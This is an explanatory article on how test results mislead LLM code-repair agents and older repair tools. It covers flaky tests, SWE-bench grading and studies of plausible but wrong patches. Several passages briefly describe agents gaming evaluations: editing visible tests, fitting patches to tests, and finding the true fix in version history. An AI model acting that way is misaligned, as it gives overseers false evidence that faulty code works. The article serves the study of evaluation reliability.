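# Reliability of evaluation signals for autonomous code-repair agents

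## What does a code-repair agent rely on, and how can it be wrong?

Automated program repair uses software to find and correct faults in other software. Much current work on it concerns code-repair agents, in which a large language model investigates a fault, edits the code, runs commands and submits a patch (a proposed set of changes to the program) with little or no human guidance. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer that supplies tools, a sandbox, memory, permissions and channels for feedback.

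Much of that feedback comes from tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the outcome with an expected one. An evaluation signal is any result that an agent or its operators take as evidence that the code is right or wrong, and test outcomes are the main kind. Compiler errors, crashes and reviewers' comments also count, but agents rely heavily on tests because they are quick, use few resources and give a clear pass or fail.

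Automated repair depended on tests long before language models. Traditional systems used hand-written templates, fixed transformation rules or a search through possible edits (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, 2025). GenProg, a search-based tool from 2012, starts from a program that fails at least one test. It makes variants by deleting, inserting and swapping statements, runs the tests on each, breeds new variants from the ones that pass most, and stops when a variant passes every test. Language models later took over writing the patch and, gradually, running the process. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 66 such systems by where the repair skill comes from and what controls the process. In some, developers fine-tune a model on repair data or design a prompt for it.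 In others, the model fills in the steps of a fixed procedure. In agents, the model picks the next step as it works.

The older tools still matter because research on them produced some early findings about misleading tests, along with two terms. A plausible patch passes all the available tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch produces the intended behaviour and breaks nothing else. Zichao Qi and colleagues analysed plausible and correct patches in a 2015 paper on such tools, which recent work on language-model repair still cites, including *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026). The findings apply only partly to agents. GenProg never reads a bug report, so it has almost nothing else to go on when the tests are thin. An agent has the report, the documentation and whatever its model learned from similar code, so it may write a correct patch even where a bad one would have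 passed the tests.

### A small fault, from report to merge

Suppose an online shop has a function, `split_bill`, that divides an amount in cents among several people. It ignores the remainder, so splitting 1,000 cents among three people gives each 333 and loses a cent. A support worker reports that splitting 10.00 three ways loses a cent and that the shares should add up to the total. The team passes the report to an agent.

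The agent first tries to reproduce the fault. It writes a script that splits 1,000 cents three ways and checks that the shares sum to 1,000. The script fails, so the agent concludes that the fault is real and that it should look at the division inside `split_bill`. Working out which part of the code causes a failure is called fault localisation, and here the agent relies on a test result to do it. If the script had passed, the agent might have searched elsewhere or chosen abstention, which means changing nothing or not attempting a repair at all.

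The agent then edits the code to round every share up and reruns the script, which fails again because three shares of 334 make 1,002. Because of this failure, the agent tries a second edit, which adds one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder. The script and the project's own test suite now pass, so the agent stops and submits the patch. The team's continuous-integration server, which runs the tests on every proposed change, reports that they pass, and a busy reviewer merges the patch.

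The patch is wrong. When 1,001 cents are split three ways, two cents are left over, but the patch hands out only one, so a cent still goes missing. The decisions about where to look, whether to edit again, when to stop and whether to merge all depended on test results, and no test included the case that would have exposed the mistake.

Code-repair agents order their work differently. Ceka and colleagues traced five agents and found localisation, patch generation and reproduction testing at the core of the workflow, but MASAI writes its tests early, while SWE-agent and OpenHands write them after the patch. MASAI and another agent, Agentless, also produce several candidate patches and rank them, so test results can affect which patch is chosen. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, lists six likely steps for a request to "fix the failing tests": run the suite,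 read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the suite again. Here the tests determine both what the agent has to fix and when it is finished. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of agents' recorded steps, classifies test failures separately from runtime errors. An agent has reason to treat them differently too, since a crash may come from the set-up and be unrelated to the edit.

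In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model judges when it has finished. A user can instead set a goal, such as a number of tests passed. A second model then checks the goal whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or runs out of turns. This guards against the agent giving up early, but a test that no correct patch can pass will keep it editing until the turns run out.

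### The four outcomes of a check

Code is either right or wrong, and a check on it either passes or fails.

| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right | True pass: the agent stops with a correct patch | False failure: the agent goes on changing code that needs no change |
| The code is wrong | False pass: the agent stops and the fault remains | True failure: the agent tries again, with a clue |

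"Right" here means matching the behaviour people intend, which the bug report and the tests only approximate. Discovering a false pass or a false failure requires evidence from outside the check.

How far to trust a pass depends on the agent as well as on the tests. In an invented example, a test suite wrongly rejects 10 per cent of right patches and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones. If an agent gets 50 patches in 100 right, 45 of those pass along with 10 wrong ones, so 18 per cent of the passing patches are wrong. If a weaker agent gets only 10 in 100 right, 9 of those pass along with 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of its passing patches are wrong. The better agent's measured success rate of 55 per cent is close to its true rate of 50 per cent because the errors nearly cancel, even though 15 of the 100 verdicts are mistaken. A real suite's error rates may also vary between agents,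 because a stronger agent's wrong patches may be subtler and pass more often.

### Random and systematic error

A wrong verdict may come and go, or it may return every time. Six sources account for most of what can go wrong in the example:

- A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same unchanged code, as when a checkout test calls a live exchange-rate service that is sometimes slow.
- Missing cases let wrong code through, since nobody wrote a test that splits 1,001 cents.
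- An over-strict assertion (the line in a test that compares the result with the expected one) ties the code to a detail that nobody requested, for instance that the spare cent must go to the last person.
- A broken environment, with a missing library or the wrong version of Python, makes tests fail before they reach the code in question.
- A stale report describes behaviour that the team has since repaired or changed on purpose, and so sends the agent after a fault that no longer exists.
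- A test that the agent wrote itself repeats the agent's own misreading, so that script and patch agree with each other and both are wrong.

Rerunning a test can expose flakiness. If a test fails on correct code in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is *p* to the power *k*. A test that fails one run in five would fail five straight runs about once in 3,000 tries. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an overloaded machine that slows one run will probably slow the next. Small failure rates also add up across a suite. If 50 tests each fail by chance once in a hundred runs, about two in five runs of the suite will have at least one failure.

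Rerunning failed tests can lead teams to accept faulty patches. Teams often rerun a failed test and accept the change once the test passes, which is sensible if the test is at fault, but not if the code itself behaves erratically. For example, a patch with a timing fault that makes a test fail in half of all runs has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in five runs.

Repeating a check does not reduce systematic error. A test suite without the 1,001-cent case will pass the bad patch on every run, and the assertion about the last person will reject a good patch just as consistently. Worse, this consistency looks like reliability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a related distinction between whether a verifier ran reliably on the intended code and whether its judgement can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. This does not quite match the distinction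 between random and systematic error, because a missing library stops the check from running properly yet produces the same false failure on every attempt. Only reading the error output or running the check on code already known to be good will reveal that problem.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

Most measurements of code-repair agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change that maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and touched the project's test files. They separated the tests in each pull request from the rest of the change. The rest is the reference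 patch, or gold patch, the human-written repair that serves as the model answer.

Then they ran the tests on the old code, applied the reference patch and ran them again. They kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. These tests are called fail-to-pass tests. Tests that pass both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check that existing behaviour still works. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

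The agent receives the issue text and the old code. When it submits a patch, the grading program restores the old code, adds the official tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test must pass. A missing test result or a patch that will not apply counts as a failure. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch meets these requirements.

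The procedure shows only that the tests reject the original, faulty program and accept the reference patch. It does not show whether they would judge other patches correctly. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request edited, so a patch can break behaviour that other files test and still count as a success. And because Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests once before the repair and once after, a flaky test could have been included if it happened to give the required results in those two runs.

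They did foresee one kind of false failure. If a test calls a function that the reference patch introduced, an agent would have to guess the function's name, so they excluded tasks whose tests failed with import or attribute errors before the patch. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for building such benchmarks automatically, calls tests that cannot run before the patch "error2pass" cases and also describes them as unfit for grading.

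In 2024, OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench researchers, had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They scored from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue text was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a score of 2 or more from any reviewer, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Both scores concern false failures. Reviewers could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-text box for other problems. The review also couldn't guarantee that the tasks would run everywhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines.

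Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) used larger tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro*. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private code from start-ups, and the reference patches average 107 lines across four files. To deal with random error, they ran the official tests several times on each reference patch and dropped any task with inconsistent results. To deal with systematic error, human reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, rewrote the issue, listed its requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. OpenAI dropped Verified in favour of Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but despite these precautions it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing Pro's tasks as well.

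### Hidden tests and visible ones

In all these benchmarks the agent never sees the official tests. If it could, it might write code that passes those tests and does little else, and the score would no longer measure repair. For *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, the evaluators also altered the standard SWE-Bench Pro set-up so that agents could not find the true repair in the project's version history. While it works, a benchmarked agent has only the repository's existing tests and those it writes itself, so it works from a different signal than the one used to grade it.

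In a working team, the tests available to a code-repair agent are usually the same ones the team uses to decide whether to merge its changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gains access to the files of the project it starts in, and these normally include the project's tests. The agent can read the tests, run them after each edit and, unless someone prevents it, change them.

An error in the tests therefore has different effects in the two settings. On a benchmark, it makes the score wrong after the agent has finished, and affects the agent's behaviour only if a developer also trains models on such tasks. In a team's repository, it changes what the agent does next. For example, the assertion that the spare cent must go to the last person marks a good patch as a failure when the test is hidden. If the agent can see the test, the assertion leads it to rewrite the good patch to give that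 person the cent, which nobody asked for.

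## What do randomly failing tests do to automated repair?

A repair tool may run its tests thousands of times on a single fault, so a flaky failure that a developer would see once a month can occur several times in one repair. Depending on when it occurs, the tool may reject a good patch or look for the fault in the wrong file.

### Why tests fail at random

Many flaky tests depend on something the program doesn't guarantee. A test may expect a database to return rows in a particular order although the query doesn't ask for one. It may draw random inputs without fixing the seed, the starting number that makes a random generator repeat its sequence. Some tests leave something behind, such as a counter they never reset, so they pass the first time and fail the second. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) lists ten such causes, including time limits that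 are too short and memory that the program reads before setting it. An older analysis, cited in *On the Impact of Flaky Tests in Automated Program Repair* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), found that the three most common causes were tests that do not wait properly for a slow operation, parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, and tests that depend on which other tests ran before them.

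Other causes lie outside both the test and the program. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and dependency resolution (selecting the libraries a program needs). When the network drops, every test that uses it may fail together.

A flaky failure is usually a false alarm, but it can also come from a sporadic bug in the program that may later cause failures in production (Gruber and Fraser, 2023, *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization*).

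### How common flaky tests are

Published figures are hard to compare because some count tests and others count runs. According to Berndt and colleagues, Google reported that flaky tests cause 3.5 per cent of runs in its continuous-integration system to fail. Qin and colleagues cite an older figure from Microsoft, where 4.6 per cent of tests were flaky. For open-source projects on the Travis service, *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a finding that 18 per cent of test-suite runs fail and that 13 per cent of those failures are flaky, which comes to about 2 per cent of all runs. According to *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), developers on Travis restarted 1.72 per cent of their builds, and nearly half of the restarted builds went from failing to passing. Some of those failures were caused by network trouble and the service's own limits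 rather than flaky tests.

The share of individual tests that are flaky is often well below 1 per cent, though the measured share depends on how many times the tests are run. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs per release on 23 releases of one quantum-computing library and found 62 flaky tests among 27,026. Berndt and colleagues ran each test only 30 times. They calculated that this gives a 99 per cent chance of catching a test that fails in 15 per cent of runs, so they will have missed many tests that fail less often.

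Berndt and colleagues studied whether language models write flakier tests than people do. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, the existing test files of four database systems and asked for additional tests. They then ran each existing and new test 30 times.

| Database system | Flaky among existing tests | Flaky among passing GPT-4o tests | Flaky among passing Mistral tests |
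|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 | 5 of 1,678 | 6 of 1,773 |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 | 1 of 550 | 4 of 560 |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 | 6 of 52,276 |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 | 47 of 100,794 |

The generated tests were flakier in most of these comparisons, but the counts are so small that one or two tests can change the result, as the MySQL figures show. Of the 115 flaky tests that the models wrote, 72 depended on query results being in an order that DuckDB does not guarantee. A prompt or an automatic check could remove most of these.

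In a second experiment in the same study, Berndt and colleagues added an assertion that fails at random half the time to existing tests, then asked the models to extend the files. The models copied the assertion into about two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. The rate may be higher for SAP HANA because models rely more on the surrounding code when a project is closed-source and so absent from their training data. A model that adds tests to a flaky suite is likely to make it flakier.

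Agents' tests in open-source projects show a similar tendency. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used static analysis, which reads code without running it, and found non-deterministic calls in 5.2 per cent of agents' tests and 3.1 per cent of people's. The gap for file access was smaller, at 4.4 against 3.5 per cent, and people used slightly more of the waiting patterns that often cause random failures. These are counts of risky code, and many of the flagged tests may never fail at random.

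### The chance of rejecting a correct patch

Suppose a patch is correct and a tool accepts it only if all *T* tests pass. Each test fails by chance with probability *p*, independently of the others. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that at least one fails, and that the tool therefore rejects the correct patch, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

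If 20 tests each fail at random in 5 per cent of runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With 1,000 tests that each fail once in 1,000 runs, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A large suite of very reliable tests can therefore reject correct patches about as often as a small suite of unreliable ones.

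Rerunning helps a great deal if the failures are independent. Suppose the tool reruns each failed test once and counts a failure only if the test fails both times. This happens with probability *p*², so the chance of rejection becomes 1 − (1 − *p*²)^*T*. For the large suite, *p*² is one in a million and the chance of rejection drops from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Rerunning adds very little work, since on average only one test in the thousand needs a second run. For the small suite, the chance drops to about 5 per cent, and a third attempt would reduce it further.

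This result does not hold when failures are correlated, as they can be on an overloaded machine. Suppose a test in the large suite that has just failed randomly has a 50 per cent chance of failing again. The probability that it fails twice is then 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, rather than one in a million, and the suite still rejects about 39 per cent of correct patches after the rerun.

Failures can also be correlated across tests. If an outage hits one run in 1,000 and makes all 1,000 tests fail, each test still fails in one run in 1,000, but the suite rejects a correct patch in only 0.1 per cent of runs, rather than the 63 per cent the formula gives. An immediate rerun during the outage would fail too. So the formula can badly overstate how often a suite fails by chance, and the rerun arithmetic can badly overstate how much a rerun helps.

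There is some evidence that flaky tests share causes. Gruber and Fraser looked at flaky tests from 48 Python projects, 12 of which had more than one flaky test. In 8 of those 12, all the flaky tests had the same fault location. This makes it a poor default to assume that flaky tests fail independently, although a shared location doesn't prove that they fail at the same time.

### What injected flakiness did to two repair tools

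In *FlakiMe*, Cordy and Papadakis (2019) measured the effect by deliberately adding flakiness. Their tool, also called FlakiMe, lets a Java test finish, then reports a failure with a chosen probability. They applied it to PRAPR and ARJA, two repair tools that predate language-model agents. They used only bugs that the tools could already repair, taken from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects with tests that expose them.

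PRAPR applies a fixed set of small code changes to suspicious statements and keeps the patches that pass every test. Because it produces the same patches each time, Cordy and Papadakis did not need to run it with flaky tests. For each plausible patch, they counted the tests that execute the changed code, used that count as *T* in the formula above, and set *p* to 5 per cent. The expected number of plausible patches fell by between 5 and almost 100 per cent across 20 bugs.

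The number of covering tests explains nearly all of that spread. For the bug Math-59, one test covers the only plausible patch, which survives 95 per cent of the time. For Chart-20, 95 tests cover the only plausible patch, which survives about 1 per cent of the time. Time-19 has two plausible patches with an average of 713 covering tests, and PRAPR has practically no chance of keeping either. On 11 of the 20 bugs, though, the chance of keeping at least one plausible patch was at least 89 per cent, often because PRAPR had several plausible patches.

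The correct patches were covered by fewer tests than the other plausible patches, and were on average 12 per cent more likely to survive. Cordy and Papadakis suggest that tools should favour patches that few tests cover. That would reduce false failures, but it could also let more wrong patches through, because those patches have been checked less.

Like GenProg, ARJA breeds new patches from earlier ones, and its results vary from run to run. Cordy and Papadakis ran the tool itself ten times per bug on 11 bugs, with and without flakiness. They made only the tests in the same class as the original failing test flaky, because they expected flakiness across the whole suite to have too strong an effect to measure. At a 5 per cent failure rate, the median number of plausible patches fell by 7 per cent for Math-58, 33 per cent for Math-50 and 83 per cent for Math-70. ARJA produced no patches for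 five of the 11 bugs, which the paper's abstract gives as half of the programs. When they raised the rate to 25 per cent, ARJA produced patches in every run for only two bugs.

"Total failure" is a little strong for some of those five. Even without flakiness, ARJA repaired Math-5 in only four of ten runs and Math-39 in seven. At the 25 per cent rate it produced three patches for Math-39 after producing none at 5 per cent, which can only be luck. Ten runs per bug are enough to show large losses but not to distinguish a repair that rarely succeeds from one that never can. The 2019 preprint reports losses of 7 to 100 per cent at an injected rate of 5 per cent, and the later published version reports 20 to 100 per cent at 10 per cent. In both versions, some repairs are barely affected and others are lost entirely.

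The injected rates are also much higher than most measured ones. If one test in 300 is flaky and fails in a tenth of its runs, the average failure rate per test is about 0.03 per cent, or about 1/150 of the 5 per cent used in the experiment. At Google's figure of 3.5 per cent of runs, about one correct patch in 29 would falsely fail a single check. FlakiMe shows which repairs are sensitive to flakiness, but its results can't be used to estimate how many patches an ordinary team would lose.

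Repair is more sensitive to random test failures than other uses of tests, because a single failed test is enough to reject a patch. Cordy and Papadakis also tried FlakiMe on mutation testing, which rates a test suite by planting artificial faults and counting how many it catches. At 5 per cent flakiness the rating, which averages over many planted faults, changed by only about 2 to 4 per cent.

### Damage to fault localisation

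Rejected patches were only part of ARJA's trouble. Flaky failures also misled it about where to make changes. Many older tools use spectrum-based fault localisation, which ranks lines of code by how often failing and passing tests execute them. PRAPR and ARJA both use a formula called Ochiai. If *f* failing tests and *s* passing tests execute a line, and *F* tests fail in total, the line's suspiciousness is

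*f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *s*)).

If one failing test and three passing tests execute the faulty division in `split_bill`, and no other tests fail, the faulty line scores 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5. If 30 unrelated tests also fail by chance, which is 1 per cent of a suite of 3,000, *F* rises to 31 and the line's score drops to 1/√(31 × 4), or 0.09. A harmless line that only one of those flaky tests executes scores 1/√31, or 0.18. ARJA discards every line with a score below 0.1, so it would keep the harmless line and drop the faulty one, and its search could not then produce the right patch.

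Cordy and Papadakis found that when every test failed at random in just 1 per cent of runs on real bugs, ARJA's precision (the share of selected statements that belonged in the selection) and recall (the share of properly suspicious statements that it selected) both fell by more than 90 per cent. A tool that ranks lines without discarding any would suffer less, because it would still reach the faulty line eventually.

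They then tested how much of ARJA's loss came from localisation. They told ARJA which failing test was real, so that flaky failures could no longer add or remove suspicious lines, but left the chance of wrongly rejecting a patch unchanged. This recovered much of the loss. ARJA repaired four more programs, and the median number of patches on others rose by up to 334 per cent. The exceptions were Math-50, which did not improve, and Math-58, where the number of patches fell by 21 per cent. On Math-58, the flaky failures had led ARJA to run fewer tests on each patch, so some of the earlier patches may have passed only because ARJA skipped tests that would have rejected them.

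Flaky tests can also make the ranking of suspicious lines unstable. Gruber and Fraser found that 80 per cent of flaky tests execute different lines on different runs, compared with 12 per cent of stable tests. In their example, a function draws a random number and returns "Big number" or "Small number", and a test passes only if it returns "Small number". The ranking then depends on which number is drawn, even though the code has not changed.

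### Putting the removed tests back into Defects4J

The maintainers of Defects4J disabled its flaky tests so that experiments would give repeatable results, and Qin and colleagues restored them. The number of distinct flaky tests is 213 in the paper's introduction but 258 in its table. When flaky tests are counted once for every buggy program version that contains them, they make up about 0.3 per cent of all tests, but 387 of the 391 bugs have at least one.

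With the flaky tests restored, fault localisation under Java 7 got worse for 90 of the 387 bugs and better for none. Under Java 8, it got worse for 141 and better for three. When it got worse, the faulty line usually dropped fewer than 20 places in the ranking, but sometimes it dropped much further, as with Chart-1, where it went from 10th to 44th.

Flaky tests harmed repair more. TBar, a tool that fills in hand-written repair templates, produced correct patches for 42 bugs without the flaky tests and for 17 with them. The number of plausible patches it produced fell from 80 to 34. Ten other tools together produced 36 correct patches without the flaky tests and 6 with them, although the figures without flaky tests come from an earlier experiment by other researchers, so the set-ups may differ slightly.

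Most of TBar's losses came from rejected patches. For 36 of the 80 bugs it had plausibly repaired, TBar still found a patch that made some failing tests pass and broke nothing, but the patch no longer counted as a full repair because a restored test still failed. Poor localisation accounts for only eight of the bugs on which TBar lost even a partial repair. Qin and colleagues therefore suggest that tools keep such partial repairs for people to review.

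Yet very little of this is random failure in the strict sense. Qin and colleagues ran each flaky test ten times in each of four combinations of operating system and Java version. In most of those environments, about 98 per cent of the tests gave the same result on all or nearly all runs. In the environment where TBar ran, about a third of the restored tests failed all ten times. Moving from Java 7 to Java 8 changed about 1,000 of the 3,940 test instances from always passing to always failing. Rerunning those tests would not prevent correct patches from being rejected. The remedy is to run them under the Java version they were written for, or to leave them out. The study is good evidence that a few bad tests can ruin a repair tool's results, but it measures consistent false failures more than random ones.

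### How a language-model agent differs

PRAPR, ARJA and TBar treat every test failure as evidence of faulty code. A code-repair agent can read the error message, see that a test timed out while connecting to a server, rerun it and conclude that its patch did not cause the failure. The agent also works from a bug report, so a few random failures should be less likely to lead it to the wrong file.

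Indirect evidence suggests that agents recover from bad directions. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave agents the output of six fault-localisation methods and analysed 16,248 repair attempts. Even when the suggested locations were completely wrong, the agents often still found the relevant code. Adding the suggestions changed the success rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, so good localisation did not help much either. The wrong suggestions came from localisation tools, not flaky tests, and an agent may find it easier to dismiss a bad hint than a test that has just failed. Still, an agent that can search the whole repository seems unlikely to collapse as ARJA did when it discarded the faulty line.

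Logs do not always show whether a failure is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application rather than a single function. The test code and log together revealed a cause for 42 per cent of them. The rest required further evidence from running the tests.

An agent can check whether its patch caused a test failure by running the test on the old code. If the test fails there too, the patch did not cause the failure. But a test that fails by chance in one run out of 20 will pass on the old code 95 per cent of the time, which wrongly suggests that the patch broke it. The agent would need 59 runs on the old code to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That may be practical for a test that takes a tenth of a second, but not for one that takes five minutes.

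A developer who has worked on a project for a year can often recognise a randomly failing test without investigating it, because the team already knows, for example, that the exchange-rate test fails on Monday mornings. An agent that starts with only the repository and the bug report lacks that knowledge unless someone has written it down. It must also recognise genuine failures that are unrelated to its patch, such as those that occur because a colleague broke something else the day before.

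*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that repairs test failures in changes that developers have not yet submitted. Before the agent starts, a filter skips known flaky tests and tests that were already failing in the repository. Together with filters for things like very large changes and automated edits, it excluded about 1.8 million of 2.6 million changes with failing tests. Ziftci and colleagues give no separate number for flakiness. The filter matters because FlowAgent's instructions ask the model to output only the modifications that will fix the failing tests, so it has no way to answer that a failure is a flake and the code needs no change. The agent also has at most 30 minutes and 100 tool calls, so it could not do many long reruns. A company without Google's records of test history would have to build a list of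 known flaky tests before it could filter them out.

No known experiment has injected random test failures into a code-repair agent's loop and measured the effect on its patches, as Cordy and Papadakis did for the older tools. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that writes tests to guide its own code, warns that flaky results could lead the agent to change correct code or discard valid tests. This concern is reasonable, but the paper lists it as a limitation and does not measure how often either happens.

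The closest experiments inject faults into the tools of more general agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates timeouts, dropped connections and incomplete responses, some of which disappear if the agent tries again. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault rate for each step, so longer tasks are more likely to hit at least one fault, just as longer test suites are more likely to produce at least one false failure. It also includes a setting in which a plausible but wrong result replaces the correct one without raising an error. A false test failure is more like this than like a timeout, because the agent receives an ordinary-looking result and has to work out for itself that it is wrong.

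## How often is a patch that passes the tests still wrong?

Random failures mostly make good patches look bad. A false pass, where a bad patch passes the tests, is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to investigate a test that passed.

Suppose a function in the shop's order form turns the text in the quantity box into a number, and a customer reports that typing 1,000 produces an error. The code below shows the function, two patches that each replace the `int(text)` line, and the whole test suite.

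```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("order at least one")
    return quantity

# Patch A: remove a comma
    quantity = int(text.replace(",", "", 1))

# Patch B: keep only the digits
    quantity = int("".join(c for c in text if c.isdigit()))

# The tests
assert parse_quantity("5") == 5
assert parse_quantity("1,000") == 1000
```

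Both patches pass both tests, but both are wrong. Patch A is an incomplete repair because it removes only the first comma, so 1,000 now works but 1,000,000 still produces an error. Patch B handles any number of commas but also strips minus signs and decimal points. A customer who types -5, which the old code rejected, now orders five items, and one who types 2.5 orders 25. Developers call a new fault like this a regression.

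Testing more examples of the reported problem would expose Patch A. Catching Patch B requires a test of something outside the bug report, and a developer who is thinking about commas may not write one. The harm also differs, because an incomplete repair leaves some customers no better off, while a regression affects people who had no trouble before the patch.

A test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right, a point that Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, takes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. To count the wrong patches that pass, researchers therefore need evidence beyond the tests those patches passed. They have run further tests, compared patches with human-written ones and asked people who know the code, and their estimates vary a good deal with the method.

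### The first measurements

The earliest figures come from *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), which re-examined patches from three similar tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs, and the developers of the other two had reported comparable success. When Qi, Long and colleagues reran the patches, many were not even plausible, meaning that they gave wrong output on at least one input in the test suite they had supposedly passed. This was true of 304 of GenProg's 414 patches. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error, and did not check the image it produced. For the PHP language, the test script was itself a PHP program and ran on the patched copy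 of PHP, so a patch that made PHP crash could also make the check report success.

Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that did produce the right output on every test input.

| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct | Share wrong | Equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 5 | 95% | 104 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 4 | 91% | 37 |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 89% | 22 |

Most of the plausible patches simply removed functionality. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no other test used it, so deleting the feature made the suite pass. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects, compared with two each for GenProg and RSRepair and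 three for AE.

In the same year, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with two independent test suites. They ran GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) on 778 faulty student versions of six small programs from a first programming course. The tools built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers checked those patches with a second suite that the tools had no access to. The median patch from each tool passed every test it was built on but only 75 per cent of the second suite, which researchers call overfitting. More thorough tests led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse.

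The 75 per cent is an average pass rate per patch, so it does not measure the share of patches that were wrong and cannot be compared with Qi and colleagues' figures.

Neither study is much evidence about the error rate of a current agent. A current agent can write any code, but GenProg could only delete, move and copy existing statements, which usually wasn't enough to produce the right patch. Of 20 defects in the same collection that a later tool could in principle repair correctly, only three had a correct patch that GenProg could generate. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg eventually produced no patches. If almost every patch a tool can write is wrong, almost every patch that passes will be wrong too, even with fairly good tests.

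The older tools could also run the tests any number of times, and they kept searching until they found a patch that passed. An agent cannot fit its patch to SWE-bench's hidden tests this way, but it can often do so with a team's own tests.

### Agents' patches against human ones

The most careful estimate for agents comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. They studied the 877 patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified from three agents: CodeStory (62 per cent of tasks resolved), LearnByInteract (60 per cent) and OpenHands (53 per cent).

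Wang and colleagues first ran the existing tests that SWE-bench leaves out, using every test file in the repository on both the agent's version and the reference version. When a test gave different results on the two versions, they reran it 20 times on the reference version to exclude flaky tests. They ignored tests of coding style. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8 per cent. One of them changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. A test in another file showed that Django's existing function could no longer decode the result.

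For the second check, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records which functions lead to the changed code.
2. It selects up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass on one version and fail on the other.
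4. It runs each promising test 20 times on both versions. It keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6 per cent. The developers' full test suite had missed 215 of these.

Two correct programs may treat an odd input differently, so a difference does not prove that the agent's patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue text, the test results and both versions of the code. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided case involved a bug that stopped users from saving certain figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent's patch let them save the figures but dropped each figure's link to the drawing canvas on reloading, whereas the reference patch kept the link. The issue text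 did not specify which behavior was required.

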